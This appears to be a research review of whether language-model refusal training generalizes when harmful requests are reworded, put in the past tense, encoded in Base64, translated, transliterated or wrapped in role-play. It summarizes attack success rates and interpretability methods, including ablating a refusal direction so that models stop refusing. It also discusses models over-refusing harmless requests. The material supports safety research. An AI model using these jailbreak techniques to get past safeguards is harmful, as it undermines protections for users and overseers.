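# Whether safety training generalizes across ways a harmful request can be presented

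## What would it mean for safety training to generalize?

Safety training is the group of fine-tuning stages that teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A typical training example states a harmful request plainly and follows it with a refusal. Users may later reword the same request, translate it, give it to a character in a role-play, or place it after demonstrations (sample exchanges in which the assistant has already complied). Safety training generalizes across these presentations of the request to the extent that a model that refuses the plain request also refuses the other forms.

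Nobody can train a model on every way a harmful request can be presented, so refusal has to generalize to presentations that safety training didn't include. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and proposed two reasons why it might not. The first, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The second, competing objectives, is that training also rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and a prompt can make refusal conflict with those objectives.

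### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the Olmo 3 models, a family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are public. Developers pretrained these models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The resulting base model continues text. Given a harmful question, it may answer, add similar questions, or ramble.

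Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into an assistant. The data are now conversations, and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of them. For a prompt x and a target answer made of tokens y₁ … yₙ, training minimizes

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. A refusal example gets no special treatment: x is a harmful request, and y is a sentence or two declining it. Few are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the mix and the model then gave safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Olmo's proportions are similar. Of the 2.27 million SFT prompts for the 7-billion-weight Think model, a version that reasons before it answers, just under 90,000 come from three safety collections, or 4%.

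Nothing in the formula refers to harm. It rewards the refusal text after this particular prompt but doesn't determine which feature of the prompt the model learns to refuse. That feature could be what the user wants, an alarming word, or a turn of phrase that happens to be common in the safety data. The training loss can be equally low in every case, but whether the refusal generalizes depends on which feature the model learned.

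Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give direct evidence that models can learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts and keep the harmless remainder. Then they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that initially refused almost nothing. After training on refusals alone, it refused all the harmless remainders, up from 3.6%. It also refused 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details. Adding normal answers to harmless prompts, with 80% of the weight in the loss, lowered the two rates to 71% and 45%. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is an unwanted kind of generalization. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports the same problem in five models. When trained only on refusals, three of them refused over 80% of harmless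 prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did so by the thirtieth.

Preference optimization usually comes next. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)]),

where Δ of an answer is how far its log-probability has risen since SFT, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a harmful request the obvious pair is a refusal marked above a compliant answer. Olmo 3 Think does something else. Its preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and its rejected answer from a very small one, whatever the topic. About 6% of the 200,000 prompts concern safety, and on those the training signal is whatever difference the two Qwen models happen to show. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which used interpretability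 tools to search Olmo's post-training data, found samples that teach compliance with unsafe requests.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model has to produce a refusal itself before training can reinforce it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward that gives full marks for refusing a harmful request, none for fulfilling it completely, and marks for helpfulness when the request is harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety RL on both plain and adversarially written harmful prompts. Olmo 3's RL data, by contrast, consist of mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category.

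Most of the refusal behavior seems to develop during SFT. Latif and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 7B models after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of its answers, while the Instruct model (the version that answers directly) did so in 3.0% after SFT. The rate rose again with DPO and was 3.9% after RL. The other 61% of the base model's answers were not necessarily refusals, since rambling is also harmless. Pretraining may still matter, since *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that the data used at the end of pretraining affects how much refusal remains after preference optimization, even when SFT and DPO are identical.

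### The gap

Take a set of harmful requests and a wrapper W, meaning text placed around a request that leaves the request itself unchanged. For each request x that the model refuses when plain, ask whether it also refuses W(x). The generalization gap for W is the share of those requests that the model now answers:

gap(W) = (requests it refuses plain but answers in W) ÷ (requests it refuses plain).

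Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests and answers the other 20. When the same requests are presented in a role-play, it answers 54 of the 180 it had refused, so the gap is 54/180, or 30%. It also refuses 8 of the 20 it had answered. The usual statistic in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. It rises from 20/200 (10%) for the plain requests to 66/200 (33%) in the role-play. That 23-point increase understates the loss because the 8 new refusals offset some of the 54 new answers. Measuring the 30% gap requires tracking each request separately.

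With 180 requests, the 30-point figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Model outputs are also partly random, so some refusals disappear when the same request is repeated. If 9 of the 180 requests refused in plain form are answered on a second plain attempt, then 5 of the 30 points may have nothing to do with role-play.

The definition also applies to other presentations. For a rewording, W(x) is the reworded request, and for demonstrations, it is the request with the sample exchanges in front. A test of generalization across presentations needs a kind of presentation that was held out of training. Olmo 3's SFT mix has about 41,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes adversarially wrapped requests, and its developers also test on WildJailbreak's evaluation set. Even if the test prompts are new, training included the same kind of presentation.

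### Measuring it

Few published numbers are gaps in this sense. Most come from benchmarks that report one rate each. HarmBench, from 2024, has a test set of 400 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Other benchmarks collect requests already in wrappers. Ettinger and colleagues ran several on each stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
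|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe responses | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| DoAnythingNow: refusals of harmful role-play prompts | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| WildJailbreak: refusals of harmful adversarial prompts | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| WildJailbreak: answers to harmless adversarial prompts | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

The later stages may well have opened a gap by improving refusal of plain requests and weakening refusal of wrapped ones. The table suggests this but can't establish it, because the rows differ in both their requests and their scoring. Some HarmBench prompts come with a document attached, so they are not all plain. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the judge used for all four rows, a model that separately rates the harm in a prompt, the harm in a response, and refusal. The HarmBench row uses its harm rating, while the other rows use its refusal rating. The direction of DPO's effect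 is also in doubt, since *Anatomy of Post-Training* found worse HarmBench results after DPO on Olmo's data, where Ettinger and colleagues found better ones.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how responses are judged. The simplest method, used by Xue and colleagues, is to look for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count any response without one as a success for the attacker. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *JailMeter* how much this can exaggerate the success rate. They ran 11 attack methods against GPT-4o mini, discarded responses containing refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Their reported scores imply that only 73 of the 330, or 22%, gave a complete answer to the original question. They then tested eight judging methods from earlier work on these 330 responses, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. One method caught nearly all the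 complete answers, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were complete answers, while two other methods caught no complete answers.

Part of this disagreement is about what should count as a harmful response. Huang and colleagues require a complete, on-topic answer. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the content would work in practice. The looser standard is better for judging whether refusal generalizes, because a model that tries to help with a burglary and botches it has stopped refusing. For estimating danger, the quality of the answer matters a great deal. Wei and colleagues kept a third label, "unclear", for responses that neither refused nor addressed the request, which seems wise. It also seems wise to report how often a model gave any final answer, as Latif and colleagues do, because an empty response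 is not a refusal.

Judge errors would matter less if they were the same for every presentation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected attack success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Plain and wrapped requests can differ in just this way. A refusal delivered in the voice of a pirate doesn't look like an ordinary refusal. If a model refuses every wrapped request and the judge mistakes 15% of those refusals for compliance, the result is a 15% gap that does not exist.

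*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance. Another judge had already flagged all of those responses as harmful, so they were hard cases, and the result is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on ordinary output. But attack success rates are calculated from flagged responses, and more attempts give a judge more chances to flag a harmless one.

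Many studies count a request as broken if any one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently works with probability p, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method got 392 attempts per request and the other got one. At p = 0.01, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 plain requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Comparing a single plain attempt with the best of fifty wrapped ones therefore measures the effect of repeated attempts as much as the effect of presentation. Repeated attempts also compound judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, then over 100 independent attempts it will declare 63% of requests broken even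 when the model refuses every time.

The wrapper may also change what the user is asking for. A story about a crime is not necessarily a request for instructions, and a model that writes the story without any usable method has arguably not behaved unsafely. Huang and colleagues found that attacks which restate or decompose a request also often change its meaning, so the model answers a milder question. Showing the judge the plain request x and asking whether the response fulfils it avoids this problem, but only if x was harmful in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts about political activities that one well-known evaluation treats as forbidden. They judged that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly fine.

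A small gap can mislead too, because a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero. Tests with harmful prompts should therefore be paired with tests for over-refusal. XSTest pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them in form or vocabulary, for example through homonyms and figures of speech. For presentations, the useful control is a harmless request in the same wrapper. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) built matched harmful and harmless prompts from shared templates and tested some of each inside jailbreak wrappers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the wrapped harmful prompts, but it also refused 56.0% of the wrapped harmless ones, compared with 31.8% without a wrapper. Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of harmless prompts without a wrapper and 31.1% with one. Both models seem to react partly to the wrapper itself,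 which protects users from that wrapper but is weak evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside it. These figures are rough, because the wrapped and unwrapped prompts were different sets and human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

### Behaviour, representation and circuit

The gap describes only behaviour. If a model refuses both x and W(x), that does not show that it represents the two requests in the same way, or that the same mechanism produces both refusals. Each of those claims needs separate evidence.

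Chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, often of several thousand numbers, for each token of the text. These vectors make up the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers transform the information at each token. A claim about representation concerns whether these vectors encode "this request is harmful" in the same way for x and W(x). Other claims concern circuits, which are sets of attention heads and feed-forward layers that together produce a behaviour, as interventions on them can show.

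A model can refuse both a plain harmful request and a role-play version of it without representing them the same way. It might refuse the plain request because it encodes the harm, and refuse the role-play because its training data contained many role-plays followed by refusals. It may also encode the harm just as clearly in the role-play but comply because a strong push to stay in character outweighs it. Different circuits can produce the same representation, because two different sets of attention heads can write the same vector into the residual stream. The same circuit can also lead to different behaviour. If the same heads pass along a strong signal from the plain request and a faint one from the role-play, the model may refuse the first and answer the second.

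To study representations, researchers often begin by subtracting averages. They run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and compute

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction, d, and a new request's score is how far its vector points along d. The choice of token matters because a direction read at the end of the request may separate harmful from harmless requests (a harmfulness direction), while one read just before the answer begins may have more to do with whether the model will refuse (a refusal direction). A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the vectors to predict a property such as harm, is more flexible. If a probe trained on plain requests still works on wrapped ones, the model encodes that property in at least partly the same way for both. Xue and colleagues compared vectors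 more directly and found that harmless requests their model refused were closer to the harmless remainders of its training prompts than requests it answered were.

All of this is correlation. A probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. To test for use, researchers intervene. Removing a direction means subtracting a vector's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · d̂)d̂,

where h is the residual-stream vector and d̂ is d scaled to length one. If h is (5, 2) and d̂ is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 2). A model that stops refusing after the removal was relying on that direction, or on something entangled with it; Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction mediates refusal. Adding the direction tests the opposite effect. Capabilities need checking afterwards, since a damaged model may also fail to refuse.

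The standard method for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Researchers run the plain request, which the model refuses, and store each component's output. They then run the wrapped request, which the model answers, and swap in the stored output of a single head. If the model refuses again, that head's output carries part of what the wrapper changed. Repeating this across components yields a candidate circuit for each presentation, and these circuits can then be compared. Because W(x) is longer than x, researchers have to decide which tokens in the two runs correspond. Models also have redundancy, so a head can look unimportant because another head does the same job when the first is replaced.

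## Does refusal carry over to rewordings and other languages?

Rewording and translation are the mildest ways to change how a harmful request is presented, because they add no character, story or sample exchanges and the user still wants much the same thing. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) treat the failure of safety to generalize across inputs with the same meaning as a distinct research problem. In the models that researchers have tested most, refusal usually carries over to widely spoken languages but often fails in languages with little text online. In 2024, it also failed on a large scale when users changed only the tense of a request.

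### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues' two explanations lead to different predictions. One, competing objectives, is that refusing conflicts with other behavior that training rewards. They trace this conflict to the training objective itself. They say GPT-4's training is based on that of InstructGPT, which was penalized during reinforcement learning for drifting from its base version and whose objective also included the pretraining loss. If this conflict causes the failures, the content of the conflicting instruction should matter, and a harmless instruction of the same form should not stop the model from refusing the request.

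Mismatched generalization can occur when a model understands a form of request that its safety training did not cover, even if the model's objectives do not conflict. The failure should therefore disappear once safety training covers that form. It should also be absent in models too weak to understand the form, so a more capable model can be less safe.

Wei and colleagues designed prompts around each explanation and compared them with altered versions. They ran 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the responses by hand. The models date from early 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparisons between paired prompts are still useful.

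Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives with a prompt that told the model to begin its response with an enthusiastic opening. Training discourages the model from declining this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and refusals rarely follow such an opening in pretraining text. GPT-4 answered 22% of the 32 requests with this prompt, 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting, and 3% when the requests were plain. Another prompt set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and with it GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered 16%. When the rules encouraged apologies and caveats instead, neither model answered any. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between openings, because 22% against 6% is only seven requests against two, and the enthusiastic opening had no effect on Claude. They also classify role-play prompts under competing objectives,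 because these prompts include detailed instructions for playing a character.

The main test of mismatched generalization used Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor answers because it couldn't read the text. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, but most of the effect depended on also telling the model to answer in Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues connect the instruction to answer in Base64 with attacks that dictate how a response begins. Competing objectives may therefore explain much of the standard example of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues also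 couldn't inspect either company's training data, so they couldn't directly check that it lacked encoded requests.

### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler change than encoding. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as questions about how people did these things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording, and counted the request as a success if GPT-4, acting as judge, accepted any of the 20 responses as a jailbreak. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

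| Model | Plain request | Past tense, any of 20 | Future tense, any of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

GPT-4o's rise from 1% to 88% reflects both the change of tense and the repeated attempts. Its success rate on the first attempt was 57%, so a single rewording accounts for 56 of the 87 points and the 19 further attempts account for the other 31. The requests must also differ a lot in how easily they succeed. If each had the same 57% chance on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, practically every request would succeed at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.43²⁰ is almost exactly 1), but 12 of the 100 never did. For many of the models,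 the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts.

A fair control would give the plain requests 20 attempts too. If each had a 1% chance per attempt, 18% would succeed at least once, so the past tense would still explain most of the gap. Judge error also builds up over repeated attempts, and it is harder to rule out because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judges disagreed. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than half of Claude's rate with GPT-4 as judge.

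Changing the tense can also turn a request for instructions into a question about history, which may deserve an answer. The judges saw the original request, but they could still count a history lesson as a success if they failed to tell the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the method worked best where general know-how was enough and was sometimes less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem in praise of a particular event. It nearly always succeeded for hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more telltale words, which often trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, some of the refusals that remained after the change of tense were responses to those words.

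Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether training could teach a model to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each followed by the same one-line refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests. The past-tense success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the data, and to zero when they made up 5%. The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones, the original model refused 3%. That rate rose to 6% with 2% refusals in the data, 22% with 5%, and 61% with 30%.

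The 2% mixture strikes a reasonable balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Llama 3 8B, running with a system prompt that encourages refusal, had a similar past-tense rate of 27% but refused 19% of the harmless requests. The experiment can't show what the model learned, because the training and test requests were reworded in the same way and Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no results for harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse questions about what people used to do would get the same score as one that had learned to recognize a harmful request in any tense.

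The gap lasted into later models. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) tested several models on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most variations but were weakest against the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI doesn't report a separate rate for the past tense, and after reading the responses, its staff concluded that scoring errors explained most of the apparent difference between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models on the whole test. One of its examples of failure is also debatable, because Opus 4, when asked about past tactics for promoting racism, described segregation laws, propaganda and discriminatory lending much as a textbook would. o4-mini failed more clearly when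 it explained, in usable detail, how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors.

Some evidence on models released in 2026 comes from persuasion, a related kind of rewording. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured single attempts at persuasion, with no feedback from earlier failures, and counted a success only when four of five judges agreed. Attempts succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A gap as wide as GPT-4o's 57% on a single attempt seems unlikely in these models, though resistance to persuasion doesn't guarantee resistance to a change of tense. Fable 5.1's higher rate than Fable 5's also shows that a later version can do worse than the one before it.

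### Language games

The past-tense experiment trained and tested on one kind of rewording. Language games, which are rules for disguising words, can test how far such training spreads. In one kind that children play, the speaker inserts a fixed syllable before every vowel. Changing the syllable gives a new variant with the same structure and roughly the same difficulty, so a researcher can train a model to refuse harmful requests in one variant and test it in another. The refusals should carry over if the model has learned to undo the disguise and judge the underlying request, but not if it has only learned to recognize one disguise.

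In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests written in some language games and found that it still failed to recognize harmful requests written in others. They concluded that safety training doesn't generalize across linguistic formats. This is stronger evidence of narrow learning than the past-tense experiment, because the test used presentations that the new safety training had left out. Finding out how similar two games must be for protection to spread would require changing one setting at a time. It would also require testing how well the model reads harmless text in each game, since it may understand one game better than another.

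### Translation

A translation keeps the meaning and changes nearly every token, so it's a demanding test of whether refusal depends on meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They put them to three small open models, translated the responses back into English, and scored them with WildGuard. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered in seven of the languages:

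| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Every row of the table uses the same requests, so the table gives a lower limit on how often refusal fails to carry over from English. Llama 3.1 refused 98.1% of the requests in English and answered 29.2% in Korean, so it must have answered in Korean at least 28% of those it refused in English. For German, this lower limit is under 2%. The amount of available text doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Llama 3.1 did worse in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, which has far less text.

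In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) present a benchmark that pairs 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length. It covers 18 languages, which they sort into four groups by amount of training data. Each request appears as a standard translation and in three altered forms. Code-switching leaves the request in English and translates only the harmful phrase. Transliteration writes the translation in a different script, such as Korean in Latin letters. The third form, which they call translationese, translates the text from English into the other language, back into English, and then into the other language again.

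The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. With standard translation, Llama answered about 8% of the harmful requests in the best-resourced group, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, and between 97% and 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. The extra round of translation raised Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51% and Llama's in Hindi from 15% to 48%, although it should only make the phrasing clumsier. Code-switching led models to answer harmful requests across all four groups, with rates of 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu on Llama.

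Transliteration produced the most extreme results. Llama answered 97% of the requests in romanized Chinese and 99% in romanized Korean and Hindi, while Aya and Qwen answered none in romanized French, Scottish Gaelic or Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the script, but something else may also be involved. Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little, yet Qwen's rates fell from 90% and 75%, respectively, for the ordinary translations to zero for the romanized ones. That drop is unexplained, so the zeros are poor evidence about refusal. The summary figures for the four groups are also hard to reconcile. In the group with the least data, one figure puts Aya's compliance at 95% and another puts it at about 35% for translated requests, so the results for single languages are a better guide.

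### One refusal direction, many languages

These behavioural results don't show whether a model has a separate way of refusing in each language. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English requests, and chose among them by how much removing each one reduced refusal. Removing the chosen English direction raised compliance in all 14 languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai also raised compliance, to close to or above 90% in the languages where the models had refused reliably. Adding a direction lowered compliance. On Gemma 2, adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

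Refusal in these languages therefore relies on something the languages share, and mostly English safety training can produce refusals in German. But the intervention acts on the step that produces the refusal, so it doesn't show that harmful requests in every language reach that step. To find where refusal fails, Wang and colleagues measured how well harmful and harmless requests separate inside the model. They used the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means complete separation and 0 means overlap. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups.

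Wang and colleagues think poor separation between harmful and harmless requests is a key reason why translated requests get through. It can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba had a separation score of 0.32 in Llama 3.1, better than German, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. They suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless one. That may be right, but it also means the score doesn't predict which languages are safe. A causal test gives their account more support. They computed the average difference between harmful requests that got through and those the model refused. Adding this difference to refused requests let 20–70% of them through, and subtracting it from requests that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them.

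Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much gloomier conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. Oppong and colleagues then compared r, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, with r′, the same difference in the other language. Their main measure is the share of the English signal that survives:

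retained = (r · r′) ÷ (r · r) × 100%.

If r is (4, 0) and r′ is (0.3, 5), the result is 1.2/16, or 7.5%. In this example, the two groups differ greatly in the other language, but almost entirely in a direction unrelated to refusal in English. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, which have 7 to 8 billion weights, the figure was below 10% for nearly every language and often negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%. The culturally adapted versions scored about the same as the literal ones and gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Part of that similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same harmless requests.

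Oppong and colleagues present this as evidence against a universal representation of harm, but it conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' results than the two titles suggest. Before computing a direction for a language, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language, which makes the remaining requests more likely to share a refusal signal. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so if a model seldom refuses in Hausa, its average Hausa request will contain little of the English refusal signal. A model can have one refusal mechanism for all languages and still fail to activate it in some. Oppong and colleagues also didn't intervene on the models or score any responses, so their figures can't show how often the models would have refused.

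To locate the failure more precisely, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from their harmless counterparts in each language. This follows earlier work that separates whether a model detects harm from whether it refuses. In the three better-resourced language groups, the probes scored an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In Yoruba and Zulu, they fell close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues infer two kinds of failure. In languages such as Swahili and Hindi, the model detects the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least data, the harm signal itself breaks down.

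This account of translation is plausible but has some weak points. A probe trained within one language may detect particular harmful words rather than harmful requests, and the test doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The probe results also cover only the standard translations, so Ifebi and colleagues' explanations for the other alterations, such as that romanized text erases the harm signal, go beyond the measurements they report. They also found that the directions the probes used in English and in other well-resourced languages were 40 to 65 degrees apart. This may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding of nearly parallel directions, because a probe's weights can point away from the average difference when other features of the text vary along with harm.

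### Which explanation fits?

Narrow training coverage best explains these failures, since models seem to be protected against the particular forms of attack that developers knew about. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a well-known attack that uses strings of characters a computer has optimized to break another model. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did worse than the older model when requests were put in the past tense. R2D2, an open model with extra training against optimized strings, had the highest past-tense success rate of all, although it was also the weakest against plain requests. OpenAI found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had largely stopped complying with older role-play prompts but were still vulnerable to the past tense.

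Fine-tuning on past-tense requests would work whether the safety data had lacked them or the model had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to answer a history question, since training can also resolve such a conflict. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in the safety data than it first appears. Evidence from the training data would be more decisive. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may refuse future-tense requests more often because safety data contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat the past as more benign. They couldn't check the explanation about safety data with proprietary models, but anyone could check it with Olmo 3 by counting how often each tense appears in its public safety data and then measuring the refusal gap for each tense.

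The competing objectives explanation is best supported when the user adds an instruction or a reason to comply, as in Wei and colleagues' tests with reversed rules. Changing only the tense of a request adds neither. Still, the o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, sometimes behaved as if they were weighing one aim against another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read summaries of their reasoning and repeatedly found that the model noted the request might be harmful, then answered because it concerned history. In these cases the model had recognized the harm, but whether it made a mistake depends on the answer, and o1's answers were often less specific than those of earlier models.

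A model that misunderstands a request can look safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI noticed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes withstood requests in low-resource languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they couldn't follow them. That protection would disappear as the models' Guaraní improved. The opposite error is possible in *Minionese*, which counts an attack as successful unless WildGuard classifies the response as a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues filter out responses that are very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood question would pass. Such replies could account for some of Llama's 100% attack success rate in Yoruba. Wei and colleagues' "unclear" label covers cases of this kind. They applied it to 62% of GPT-4's responses and 91% of Claude v1.3's when the requests were in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher.

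The harmless twins in *Minionese* can help separate poor comprehension from poor safety. If a model answers the harmless Yoruba requests correctly and also answers the harmful ones, it understands Yoruba but its safety training has not carried over to it. If it gets the harmless ones wrong, a high success rate for the harmful requests is weak evidence about refusal. For Hindi and Swahili, the probe results already favour a failure of safety training, because the models seem to distinguish the harmful requests from their twins but still answer many of the harmful ones.

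## Does refusal carry over to role-play?

A role-play prompt gives the model a character and a situation, but it states the harmful request in the same words as a direct prompt. If a model refuses the direct request and answers the role-play version, it can't have failed to read the request, as it might have in Yoruba or Base64. Role-play is therefore a clear test of whether refusal depends on the request itself, and in the small open models that researchers have studied most closely, it mostly doesn't.

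Shah and colleagues showed in 2023 that personas could get harmful answers out of chat models, and Li and colleagues did the same with fictional scenarios in 2024. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reused Shah and colleagues' prompts on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With a persona, the models gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of the questions, compared with 0.5–4.5% without one.

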